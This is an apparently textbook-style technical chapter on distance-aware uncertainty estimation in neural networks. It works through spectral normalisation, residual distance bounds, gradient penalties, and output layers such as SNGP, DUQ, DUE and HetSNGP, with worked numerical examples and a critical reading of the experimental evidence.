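Computing the largest singular value exactly is slow for a big layer, and the weights change at every training step. *Power iteration* estimates it with much less computation. It starts with any vector of length 1, multiplies it by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of the vector along $(1,1)$ by 45 and the part along $(1,-1)$ by 5, so after a few rounds the vector points almost exactly along $(1,1)$. The estimate $\lambda$ is the factor by which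 $W$ lengthens the current vector. Starting from $(1, 0)$, $\lambda$ is 5 at first, 6.67 after one round and 6.71 after two.

During training one round per step is usually enough, because the weights move only a little between steps and the algorithm can continue from the vector it had before. The training algorithm then applies this rule:

$$W \;\leftarrow\; \begin{cases} \dfrac{c}{\lambda}\, W & \text{if } \lambda > c \\[4pt] W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

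With a cap $c$ of 0.95, the rule multiplies the example matrix by 0.95/6.71, or about 0.142. The rows become (0.42, 0) and (0.57, 0.71), and the largest singular value becomes 0.95. Power iteration never overestimates the largest singular value, but it can underestimate it if stopped early, which leaves the rescaled matrix's largest singular value above the cap. If it had stopped at an estimate of 5, the largest singular value after rescaling would have been 1.27.

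Rescaling also shrinks the smaller singular value, from 2.24 to 0.32. Spectral normalisation alone therefore limits stretching but does not prevent collapse. For example, the toy map that drops the second coordinate has the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Its largest singular value is 1, so a cap of 1 leaves it unchanged.

### Residual connections and the lower bound

Protection against collapse comes from combining the cap with a particular kind of layer. A *residual block* computes a correction $g(x)$ and adds it to its own input, which takes a shortcut around the weights:

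$$f(x) = x + g(x)$$

Suppose that $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\alpha$. Two inputs a distance $d$ apart start out $d$ apart on the shortcut, and the corrections can move them towards or away from each other by at most $\alpha d$. Their distance after the block is therefore at least $(1-\alpha)d$ and at most $(1+\alpha)d$. After $n$ blocks the bounds multiply:

$$(1-\alpha)^n\, d(x,x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^n\, d(x,x')$$

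Liu and colleagues justify normalising the weights with this result, which earlier work on residual networks had established. The result requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input. It also requires $\alpha$ to be less than 1, because the lower bound is zero when $\alpha = 1$.

To remove the second coordinate in the toy problem, a block needs the correction $g(x_1,x_2) = (0, -x_2)$, which has $\alpha = 1$. If $\alpha$ is capped at 0.95, the block can remove at most 95% of that coordinate. This would map $(0, 100)$ to $(0, 5)$, which is still distinguishable from $(0,0)$. But each further block can remove 95% of what is left. The table gives the bounds for a network of 12 blocks.

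| Largest stretch $\alpha$ of each correction | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.95 | 0.0000000000000002 | 3,000 |
| 3 | none | 17 million |

Only the first row would be much use to an engineer. At 0.5, the guarantee allows two inputs 100 units apart to end up 0.02 apart, and at 0.95 it is practically useless, even though the theorem's condition still holds. These are worst cases, which a network reaches only if every block shrinks the same direction as much as it can. A trained network may preserve distances far better, but the bound wouldn't explain this, because it would be a result of the training.

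A small $\alpha$ also limits what the network can compute, because each block can make only a tiny correction and so does little more than copy its input. Liu and colleagues warn that an overly strict limit has this effect and lowers accuracy. They recommend preserving distances approximately, with the cap chosen on validation data.

### Where practice departs from the theorem

Image classifiers break the theorem's conditions in several ways, most obviously by reducing dimension. Gogulapati's network, for example, turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 photo into 512 features. A linear map from 3,072 dimensions to 512 sends at least 2,560 independent directions to zero, and nonlinear layers can't avoid the loss either, so no positive lower bound holds for all pairs of inputs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes exact preservation impossible, but add that distances can still be approximately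 preserved after a large cut in dimension. This is plausible for photos, which fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

Shrinking an image by averaging preserves coarse patterns but removes fine ones. If a layer replaces each two-by-two square of pixels with its average, a plain grey picture and a fine black-and-white checkerboard both become plain grey, although they were far apart as inputs. Two plain pictures that differ slightly in brightness stay distinct. Postels and colleagues cite a frequency analysis by Smith, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, to explain why spectral normalisation works in convolutional residual networks despite this loss.

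Convolutional layers cause a further problem because the full matrix for sliding a small filter across an image is enormous. Finding its exact singular values at every step takes too much computation, and Postels and colleagues mention evidence that the popular approximations behave poorly. One common shortcut rearranges the filter's weights into a small matrix and normalises that. For example, a three-by-three filter with all nine weights equal to 1 has a largest singular value of 3 when rearranged into a single row. Applied to a uniformly grey image, the same filter adds up nine equal pixels and so multiplies the brightness by 9. Capping the small matrix's largest singular value at 0.95 would therefore permit a real stretch of 2.85, well above the limit that the lower bound needs.

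Batch normalisation can also undo the cap. It divides each channel by its spread, so if the normalised weights have shrunk a channel's spread to 0.1, batch normalisation stretches the channel tenfold. Among the methods Postels and colleagues describe, only DUE also constrains batch normalisation layers. DUE is a relative of SNGP that approximates the Gaussian process differently.

Then there are the caps that researchers choose. Postels and colleagues searched values from 1 to 15 for SNGP. The best was 6 on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and DUE did best on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 9. (The formula printed in their paper would make a larger value stricter, but their figure captions state that a larger value means weaker regularisation, which is how a cap behaves.)

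Any cap of 1 or more removes the lower bound. The correction $g(x) = -x$ has a stretch of 1, so such a cap allows it, and the block then outputs zero for every input. With $\alpha = 7$, the formula guarantees only that the distance after a block is at least $-6$ times the distance before, which is always true because distances can't be negative. The upper bound after 12 such blocks is about 69 billion times the original distance. A high cap may also have no effect, since the rule changes a matrix only if its largest singular value exceeds the cap.

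The high values probably result from the selection criterion. Postels and colleagues chose the cap that gave the lowest validation loss, and the validation set contains only ordinary inputs. The loss therefore measures how well the network classifies cats and dogs, but not whether it maps aeroplanes to the same features. An engineer who tunes the cap this way should expect a loose one.

### Gradient penalties and reconstruction

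The *gradient penalty* works on the trained function instead of the weights. During training it adds a term to the loss:

$$\lambda_{\text{gp}} \left( \lVert \nabla_x h(x) \rVert_F - 1 \right)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x h(x)$ measures how much each feature changes when each input number changes slightly, and the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The penalty is two-sided, so it grows when the features change too little or too much with the input, and the weight $\lambda_{\text{gp}}$ sets its strength. DUQ, which compares an input's features with one centre per class, uses this penalty.

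The gradient penalty works with any kind of network, whereas spectral normalisation needs residual blocks. However, the penalty targets total sensitivity to the input, and a network can meet that target while ignoring some input directions completely. For example, the map $h(x_1,x_2) = (x_1, 0)$ has a gradient norm of exactly 1 everywhere, so its penalty is zero even though it sets the second coordinate to zero.

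The penalty also slows training, because the algorithm has to differentiate through a gradient for every example in a batch. Spectral normalisation adds an amount of computation that doesn't depend on the batch size. Postels and colleagues timed these methods with a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training took 1.14 milliseconds per photo, SNGP 2.47 and DUQ 3.68. The extra time was mostly in training. At prediction time, all the methods with one of these two regularisers took between 0.35 and 0.49 milliseconds, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary network.

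Postels and colleagues also tried many weights for DUQ's gradient penalty, from 0 up to 0.5 on MNIST. The best weight was 0 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They chose it by validation loss too, so the result shows that the penalty didn't help with images like the training data, but it doesn't show how the penalty affects unfamiliar ones.

Another remedy is to train a second small network, a decoder, to rebuild the input from the classifier's features. This keeps the classifier from discarding too much information, because the decoder needs it. The method doesn't use distances between inputs, takes little time (1.34 milliseconds per photo in the same timings), and doesn't depend on the type of network. But it doesn't guarantee that the features preserve distances, so it is a poor match for a Gaussian process output layer, which relies on them.

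### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also add corrections to a running vector, so Liu and colleagues present SNGP as a method for both transformers and image networks. They test it on BERT, a language model that can classify text after further training.

The residual argument covers only part of a transformer. The rule for capping $\alpha$ assumes that a correction consists of a weight matrix followed by a simple function, which is true of the feed-forward layers but not of the attention layers. Attention replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the text, and the weights in that average depend on the vectors. For example, a text might have three words represented by the numbers $q$, 10 and −10, with every weight matrix equal to 1. When $q$ is 0, the average for the first word is 0. When $q$ is 0.1, the average is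 about 5.8. The layer stretches a change of 0.1 almost sixtyfold even though none of the matrices stretches its input, and the factor grows without limit as larger numbers replace 10 and −10. Capping the weight matrices therefore doesn't limit how much attention can stretch distances, unless something else limits the size of the vectors.

Layer normalisation does limit their size, but it can also cause collapse. It subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its spread, so $(1,2,3)$ and $(2,4,6)$ produce the same output. BERT applies this step after adding the shortcut to the correction, so the shortcut no longer carries the input through intact. The right distance to preserve is also harder to define for text, since two sentences can differ by one word and mean opposite things. Good results on BERT support SNGP as a whole, but they don't show that its features preserve distances in meaning.

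### Whether preserved distances improve the warning signal

Since the theorem guarantees so little in practice, the case for spectral normalisation depends on experiments. Liu and colleagues trained four versions of a small residual network on two crescents of points and compared their confidence on a separate cluster absent from the training data. The ordinary network mapped the new points close to the training points. Spectral normalisation improved the features, but with an ordinary output layer the network remained confident far from the data. A Gaussian process output layer without spectral normalisation was still overconfident, especially near the new cluster, because the features had collapsed. Only the version with both became uncertain away from the training data. The example has just two dimensions, but it shows that neither part of SNGP can replace the other.

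Mukhoti and colleagues' digit experiment supports the same conclusion, but the older networks that confused clothing with digits lacked both residual connections and a constraint on the weights. The comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered, or rule out that any strong regulariser would have prevented the confusion.

The most careful test of these points is in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026). They took the input columns of 13 real tables, on subjects such as concrete, abalone and wine, and generated the numbers to predict from known random processes. This let them calculate a network's expected error at each point, given the training data and excluding irreducible noise, which they used as the true epistemic uncertainty. They then compared each method's ranking of the points by estimated uncertainty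 with the true ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated rankings.

They trained eight methods in three versions. The first was the ordinary network. The second had spectral normalisation on every layer before the output, with a cap between 0.5 and 3 chosen by a search. The third was a control with strong *weight decay*, a standard technique that keeps all weights small. If spectral normalisation helped only by restraining the network, weight decay should help as well. The second and third versions each had their own search for good training settings.

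The distance-preservation score is the rank correlation between input distances and feature distances, calculated on the quarter of 20,000 random pairs of points that were closest together as inputs. Compared with the ordinary network, the score rose by 0.21 on average with spectral normalisation and by 0.01 with weight decay. The table shows these changes.

| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Preservation, spectral normalisation | Ranking of true uncertainty, spectral normalisation | Ranking of true uncertainty, weight decay |
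|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian over last-layer weights (Laplace) | +0.17 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Laplace with a prior over functions | +0.16 | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| Second network that predicts errors | +0.35 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Network that outputs its own uncertainty (evidential) | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Weights sampled from late training (SWAG) | +0.24 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | +0.24 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
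| Ensemble | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ensemble trained on subsets of the data (bagging) | +0.15 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Spectral normalisation improved distance preservation for every method, but it improved the ranking only in the first four rows, where the uncertainty estimate comes from a single network's features. In the other four rows, the estimate is the disagreement between networks, or between random variants of one network, which depends much less on how the features are arranged. SWAG's ranking became clearly worse. On this evidence, an engineer with an ensemble has little reason to add spectral normalisation to improve its disagreement score.

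Spectral normalisation also made the networks more accurate. In the first four rows it cut their prediction error by more than half, while weight decay cut it by between 9% and 36%. Better uncertainty estimates might therefore have come with better predictions. To check this, Wizgall and colleagues regressed the gain in the estimates on the changes in preservation, accuracy and depth. They measured the gain here by how well the estimates tracked the spread of functions that remained plausible given the data. For the two Laplace methods, preservation accounted for most of the gain. Once the regression included it, whether a network had used spectral normalisation or weight decay explained nothing more. For the error-predicting and evidential methods, networks whose preservation rose more did not gain more, so something else must have helped them. The regression is correlational, but it goes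 further than any comparison of finished methods.

The results also fit the theory on depth. Deeper ordinary networks preserved distances less well, with a correlation of −0.57 between depth and preservation, and spectral normalisation improved preservation more in deeper networks. With spectral normalisation, the automatic search also picked deeper networks. For the Laplace method with a prior over functions, the average rose from 1.4 residual blocks to 2.6.

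But this setting was favourable for distance preservation. The tables had between 4 and 21 input columns and the networks had at least 32 features, so they didn't have to lose dimensions. The networks used no convolutions or batch normalisation. After rescaling, the plain distance between two rows of a table is a fairly sensible measure of how different they are. Work on photos has none of these advantages. The networks also predicted a number rather than a class, and the same study's wine experiment, which belongs with the tests on unfamiliar classes, includes a shift that is hard to detect by distance.

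The evidence for spectral normalisation is weaker on photos. Steger and colleagues report that it has minimal impact when the network already has residual connections, which they argue are often enough on their own to keep the features distance-aware. But it made a clear difference in Wizgall and colleagues' networks, which also had residual connections. One possible reason for the disagreement is that image networks usually contain batch normalisation, which can cancel the cap. Another is that the studies measured different things. Steger and colleagues mainly scored OOD detection and calibration, and had no true uncertainty to compare with. Their finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to add a distance signal to a finished model, because few pretrained networks use spectral normalisation.

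Postels and colleagues tested whether the strength of regularisation is related to the quality of the uncertainty. They trained networks on MNIST digits at many strengths, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and scored how well the uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between regularisation strength and this score was 0.76 for the reconstruction method and −0.83 for DUQ's gradient penalty, so a stronger gradient penalty tended to make the uncertainty worse. SNGP and Mukhoti and colleagues' method both use spectral normalisation, and their correlations were 0.58 and −0.30.

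The signs of the last two figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear whether the correlation is with the cap or with the strength of regularisation, which increases as the cap gets smaller. SNGP did better with looser normalisation if the correlation is with the cap, and with tighter normalisation if it is with the strength. Either way, the same technique had opposite effects in the two methods, though neither correlation is strong. The plots for detecting other datasets as foreign didn't show a clear trend for these methods either.

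Postels and colleagues suspect that the problem is the distance measure, because straight-line distance between pixels means little for images. They may well be right, but their experiment has another weakness. The network had three hidden layers of 100 units and no residual connections, so no setting of the cap could produce a lower bound. If anything, tightening the cap would have shrunk the small singular values further. The experiment is a good reason not to expect a better signal from adding spectral normalisation to an arbitrary network, but it doesn't test spectral normalisation with residual connections, the combination that the theory recommends.

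An engineer can learn more by checking a particular network directly than by knowing its cap. Wizgall and colleagues' preservation score needs only pairs of inputs and their features. For photos, the distances between inputs should match human judgment, with two cats closer together than a cat and a fox, because pixel distance misjudges corruptions like noise and blur. If the features place the cat and the fox no further apart than the two cats, they have lost the difference, and no distance score built on them can recover it.

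## Making the output layer respond to distance

Even if the features preserve distances, an ordinary output layer does not measure how far a feature vector lies from the training features. SNGP therefore replaces that layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Its logits shrink towards zero and its variance grows as an input moves away from the training data.

### A Gaussian process with one training point

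A Gaussian process (GP) predicts an unknown function from some of its values. It starts with an assumption about the function before any data arrive: the value at any single point follows a bell curve with mean zero, and the values at neighbouring points are similar. A formula known as the *kernel* sets how similar. SNGP uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which depends only on the distance between two feature vectors:

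$$k(h, h') = \sigma^2 e^{-\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 / 2}$$

The number $\sigma$ is the *amplitude*, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the function before any data is observed. With $\sigma = 1$, the kernel is 1 at distance 0, 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3.

Suppose each photo has a single feature, and the unknown function is the gap between the cat logit and the dog logit. There is one training photo, at feature 0, with an observed gap of 5.5 and a noise variance of 0.1. (A real label only says "cat". The version for class labels comes later.) The rules for combining bell curves give the mean and variance of the gap at distance $d$ from the photo:

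$$m(d) = \frac{k(d)}{1 + 0.1} \times 5.5, \qquad v(d) = 1 - \frac{k(d)^2}{1 + 0.1}$$

At the photo, the fitted logit is 5, slightly below the observation, because the GP treats part of the observation as noise. The confidence is the logistic function of the mean divided by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}$, the same correction as in the earlier section on Bayesian last layers. The last two columns below change only the mean (with the variance held at 0.09) or only the variance (with the mean held at 5).

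| Distance | Mean | Variance | Confidence | Only the mean changes | Only the variance changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.03 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Nearly all of the fall in confidence comes from the mean returning to zero. The variance has little effect because it never exceeds 1, and a variance of 1 only shrinks a logit of 5 to 4.2. A larger amplitude increases this effect. With $\sigma = 10$, the variance approaches 100 far from the photo, and the confidence at distance 1 is down to 0.66. Even with the mean held at 5, the confidence far away would drop to 0.69.

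An RBF kernel keeps the mean from growing with distance from the training data, whereas in the ReLU networks with a Gaussian over their last-layer weights, the mean kept growing and the variance had to offset its effect on confidence.

For $N$ training points the formulas become

$$m(h) = \mathbf{k}^\top (K + sI)^{-1} y, \qquad v(h) = k(h,h) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + sI)^{-1} \mathbf{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{k}$ lists the kernel values between the new input and each training point, $K$ holds the values for every pair of training points, $y$ lists the observed logits and $s$ is the noise variance. When the new input is far from all the training points, every entry of $\mathbf{k}$ is close to zero, so the mean returns to zero and the variance to its starting value.

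This is impractical for a large classifier for two reasons. First, $K$ is too large. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photos, so $K$ would have 2.5 billion entries, and inverting it would take on the order of $N^3$, or about $10^{14}$, operations. Training also changes the features at every step, so the inverse would go out of date. Second, the labels are classes, not noisy logits, so the exact formulas no longer apply. SNGP uses random features to handle the size of $K$ and a Laplace approximation to handle the labels.

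### Random cosine features

SNGP passes the features $h$ through a layer of $D$ cosines:

$$\Phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\, \cos(W h + b)$$

The entries of $W$ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and the entries of $b$ are random angles between 0 and $2\pi$. SNGP draws them once, before training, and keeps them fixed. Liu and colleagues use 1,024 cosines in most experiments and 2,048 for BERT.

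The cosines work because the product of two of them is a sum: $2\cos A \cos B = \cos(A - B) + \cos(A + B)$. Let $A$ be $w \cdot h + b$ for one input and $B$ be $w \cdot h' + b$ for another. The random angle cancels out of $A - B$, and it makes the $\cos(A + B)$ term average to zero. That leaves $\cos(w \cdot (h - h'))$, whose average over the random $w$ is exactly $e^{-\lVert h-h' \rVert^2/2}$. So multiplying the two lists of cosines entry by entry and adding up gives approximately the RBF kernel:

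$$\Phi(h) \cdot \Phi(h') \approx k(h, h')$$

Each logit is then a weighted sum of the cosines, $g_k(h) = \beta_k \cdot \Phi(h)$, with trainable weights $\beta_k$. This turns the GP over 50,000 photos into a linear model with 1,024 weights per class, and the matrix to invert has about a million entries.

Approximating the kernel with $D$ cosines gives an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{D}$, or about 0.03 for 1,024 cosines. At distance 5 the true kernel is 0.000004, but the approximate one may well be 0.03 or −0.03, and the error doesn't shrink further out because cosines don't decay. In the one-photo example, this would make the far-away mean vary by about 0.16 in either direction, for a confidence of about 0.53. A real layer adds up such errors from thousands of photos. In Liu and colleagues' test on a one-dimensional regression problem, the random features closely followed an exact GP apart from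 these periodic fluctuations.

This qualifies a theorem in the same paper. Liu and colleagues prove that SNGP's prediction approaches an even split across the classes as an input moves away from the training data, if the features preserve distances. The proof relies on the RBF kernel going to zero with distance, which the cosine approximation does only on average.

### The Laplace step

The layer still needs a variance for each logit. SNGP takes it from a Laplace approximation, the same kind of bell curve over the output weights as in the Bayesian last-layer method. The inverse covariance of that curve, or *precision*, is

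$$\hat\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i (1 - p_i)\, \Phi_i \Phi_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training photo $i$ and $\Phi_i$ is its list of cosines. The variance of a new input's logit is $\Phi(h)^\top \hat\Sigma\, \Phi(h)$.

$\tau$ is the *ridge term*, the precision that each output weight has before any data. Liu and colleagues also use the letter for the prior variance of the weights, which is the reciprocal, so a reader who copies $\tau$ from one formula into another can end up with the reciprocal of the intended value. An earlier version of the method, in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), avoids the problem by fixing $\tau$ at 1.

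The factor $p_i(1 - p_i)$ has a large effect, ranging from 0.25 for a photo on the decision boundary to almost zero for one that the network classifies with near certainty. A confidently fitted photo provides little evidence about the output weights because a small change in them barely alters its loss. The table shows the variance at feature 0 after 100 training photos at that feature, with unit amplitude and a ridge term of 1. Far from that feature, the variance is 1.

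| Predicted probability of each photo | Weight of each photo | Variance at the photos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.91 |

The last row is for a network that fits its training photos almost perfectly. Its variance is nearly the same in the middle of the training data as far from it, though its mean still returns to zero far away. Lowering the ridge term to $\tau = 0.001$ restores the contrast, with a variance of about 10 at the photos and 1,000 far away.

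With $K$ classes there is in principle one such matrix per class, weighted by that class's own probability. For ImageNet, a large photo collection with a thousand classes, that would mean about a billion numbers. Liu and colleagues therefore use one shared matrix for tasks with many classes, with weights $p^*_i(1 - p^*_i)$, where $p^*_i$ is the highest class probability. The shared covariance is a lower bound on the individual ones, not an upper bound as they describe it, because $p^*(1-p^*)$ is at least as large as the weight for any other class, and larger weights mean higher precision and lower variance.

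The last step merges mean and variance into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g(h)}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda\, v(h)}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\pi}{8}$$

When the logits share one variance, they all shrink by the same factor, so the confidence falls but the predicted class stays the same. Another method is to draw several sets of logits from the bell curve and average their softmax probabilities. Liu and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly.

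The amplitude $\sigma$ controls how strongly the variance counts. Liu and colleagues choose it by minimising the log loss on a small held-out set of ordinary inputs, and the chosen values run from 0.001 for bacterial DNA to 20 for CIFAR-10. They report that it makes little difference to OOD detection, probably because multiplying every uncertainty by a constant preserves the ranking. That reasoning holds for the variance alone, but rescaling the variance can change how inputs rank by merged confidence. For example, an input with a logit gap of 5 and a variance of 1 gets a higher confidence than one with a gap of 3 and a variance of 0.1, but a lower confidence if both variances are ten times larger.

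### The complete algorithm and its cost

Training an SNGP classifier goes as follows:

1. Draw $W$ and $b$ at random and freeze them. Set the precision matrix to $\tau I$.
2. For each batch of training examples, update the hidden weights and the output weights $\beta$ by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss, plus a penalty on large $\beta$. Then apply spectral normalisation to the hidden weights.
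3. During the last pass through the data, also add each example's $p_i(1-p_i)\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top$ to the precision matrix.
4. Invert the precision matrix once.

To classify a new input:

1. Run the network once to get the features $h$, and compute the cosines $\Phi(h)$.
2. Compute the logits $\beta_k \cdot \Phi(h)$ and the variance $\Phi(h)^\top \hat\Sigma\, \Phi(h)$.
3. Shrink the logits by the variance and apply the softmax.

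The variance is not part of the training loss, so training does not push the network toward a large variance in the right places. Its usefulness depends on the features and the settings. Strictly, the hidden layers should also stay fixed during the last pass, since the matrix describes the output weights for one set of features. Liu and colleagues found that leaving these layers unfrozen made no significant difference, presumably because the features have almost stopped changing by then.

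The mean takes $D$ multiplications per class to compute and the variance about $D^2$, or a million, regardless of the number of training examples. In the 2020 experiments, a large residual network on CIFAR-10 took 3.91 milliseconds per photo with an ordinary output layer and 6.25 milliseconds as SNGP, which then averaged ten random draws of the logits. An ensemble of ten networks took 38.1 milliseconds.

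### What each part contributes

Liu and colleagues test the parts on two problems with points in a plane. One is the two crescents, usually called *two moons*. The other, *two ovals*, has two flat clusters that a straight line can separate. Each class has 500 points, and they leave another cluster out of the training data. In both problems, the network first projects the two coordinates to 128 numbers, so it doesn't have to lose any dimensions.

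| Version | Uncertainty away from the training data |
|---|---|
| Plain network | Low except near the decision boundary |
| Spectral normalisation only | Low, although the features keep the new cluster separate |
| GP output layer only | Higher in places, but still follows the decision boundary |
| Both (SNGP) | High, much like the exact GP |
| Exact GP on the two coordinates | High everywhere away from the data |

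The exact GP works on the raw coordinates with no network. Its result serves as the ideal because distance in the plane is meaningful. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, both with ordinary output layers, were uncertain only near the boundary.

Liu and colleagues' evidence consists of coloured maps of uncertainty, with no score for how closely SNGP matches the exact GP. They show the normalisation-only version only in a six-layer network on the crescents, while the comparison with the exact GP uses twelve layers. The maps also don't show how much each part matters on photos, where the GP layer accounts for most of the improvement in the benchmarks.

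### Class centroids: DUQ

Distance can also enter the output layer without a Gaussian process. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, introduced DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which stores one *centroid* per class, a typical feature vector, and scores a new input by how close it comes to each:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c\, h(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

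Here $e_c$ is the centroid of class $c$, a vector with $n$ entries, and $W_c$ is a trainable matrix for that class. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. With $\ell = 0.1$, the score is 0.61 if the entries differ from the centroid's by 0.1 on average, 0.14 if they differ by 0.2, and 0.01 if they differ by 0.3. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and if that score is low, it is a sign that the input may be far from the training data.

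Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores needn't add up to 1, so an aeroplane can get a low score for both cat and dog. But an ambiguous photo also gets low scores for both, because the network learns to place the features of overlapping classes between the centroids. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had no formal way to tell the two cases apart.

Networks of this kind date from the 1990s, but researchers dropped them because the centroids were unstable and the gradients vanished. DUQ treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and updates each centroid as a slow moving average of its class's features, keeping between 99% and 99.9% of the old value at each step. A two-sided gradient penalty guards against feature collapse. On the two crescents, the network was certain only on the training data. It did much worse without the penalty, or with a one-sided version that only prevents the output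 from changing too fast. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say they can't fully explain this, because the penalty doesn't rule out collapse mathematically.

They also give an example of a limit that affects every method based on features. Suppose the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, both $x_1$ and $x_2$ normally lie near zero, and a new input has $x_2 = 1{,}000$. The classifier should flag the input if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but ignore $x_2$ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two situations.

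DUQ has trouble with many classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that it failed to reach a reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a 50-layer residual network. The researchers blamed the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation. With carefully chosen settings they could then train the whole network, but the results varied a lot. This version detected house numbers with an OOD AUROC of 0.887 and a spread of 0.063, compared with 0.896 and 0.016 for Mukhoti and colleagues' density method.

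The failure isn't universal. The 2020 SNGP paper reports a DUQ model with 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 1.3 points below the ordinary network, though that model used a different architecture, a wide residual network with 28 layers. The number of weights is probably part of the problem too. Each class has its own matrix $W_c$, so with 512 centroid entries and the 2,048 features of a 50-layer residual network, a thousand classes would need about a billion weights, roughly forty times as many as the network itself has.

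The penalty's weight is also hard to choose. The introduction *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends cross-validation, which tests settings on held-out parts of the training data, but when Postels and colleagues searched for a weight using validation data, they ended at zero. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) avoids choosing a weight by replacing the penalty with a network whose structure guarantees both bounds of the bi-Lipschitz condition.

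### Inducing points: DUE

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) keeps the Gaussian process but approximates it with *inducing points*, a small set of artificial training points that represent the full dataset. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, place these points in feature space. They initialize the points by clustering the features of some training examples, and training then moves them so that the approximation matches the full Gaussian process as closely as possible. Ten points were enough for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which is similar to using one centroid per class, and the model ran only 3% slower than one with a softmax layer.

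Van Amersfoort and colleagues also found a reason a GP layer can make feature collapse worse. Standard GP training minimises a data-fit term plus a complexity penalty, the logarithm of the determinant of $K + sI$. Suppose there are two training photos, the kernel has unit amplitude and the noise variance is 0.1. If the photos' features are far apart, the determinant is $1.1^2 = 1.21$ and the penalty is 0.19. If their features are identical, the determinant is $1.21 - 1 = 0.21$ and the penalty is −1.56. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving features closer together. SNGP doesn't have this term, although ordinary classification loss can still cause collapse.

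SV-DKL, an older GP method, had an OOD AUROC of 0.498 for telling CIFAR-10 photos from house numbers when the GP was placed on an ordinary network, which is no better than chance. With a residual network and spectral normalisation, the AUROC was 0.959, and accuracy rose from 93.6% to 95.7%. The two networks also differed in architecture, so spectral normalisation may not account for all of the improvement.

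The main argument for inducing points over random features is that random features can lose their uncertainty on large datasets. A model with 1,024 cosines has only 1,024 weights per output, and enough varied training data determines all of them, leaving no uncertainty even where there are no data. An exact GP doesn't have this limit. Even with a million copies of the training photo at feature 0, the GP's variance at distance 3 would be 0.9999. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show the effect on a regression problem with a gap in the middle of the data. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide. With a million, it was as narrow as on the data, while DUE's uncertainty looked similar at both sizes.

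Liu and colleagues repeated this type of test and found a fault in the inducing-point GP. Its mean didn't return to zero in the gap, and its predictions there depended on where the inducing points were. They add that newer versions may have fixed this. The mean matters because it accounted for nearly all of the lost confidence in the one-photo example. The million-point regression is also a hard case for SNGP, since every point there counts in full toward narrowing the variance, whereas in classification the factor $p(1-p)$ slows the narrowing. An engineer with millions of examples should still compare the variance on ordinary and foreign inputs before relying on it.

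### Adding label noise: HetSNGP

SNGP has no separate component for labels that are wrong or arbitrary. Such labels can occur in ImageNet, which includes about a hundred dog breeds that human labellers often confuse. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021) adds this component in a method called HetSNGP. The "het" stands for heteroscedastic, meaning that the amount of noise depends on the input.

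The GP layer first produces logits $f$, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The model then adds random noise to $f$, with a spread that a small extra network predicts from the features. The noise can be correlated between classes, so that it swaps the ranking of two similar breeds more often than that of a breed and a teapot. The full table of correlations for the 21,843 classes of the largest ImageNet version would have 477 million entries per photo, so the extra network predicts a compressed form. To classify a photo, the model draws several noisy sets of logits, applies a softmax to each and averages the results.

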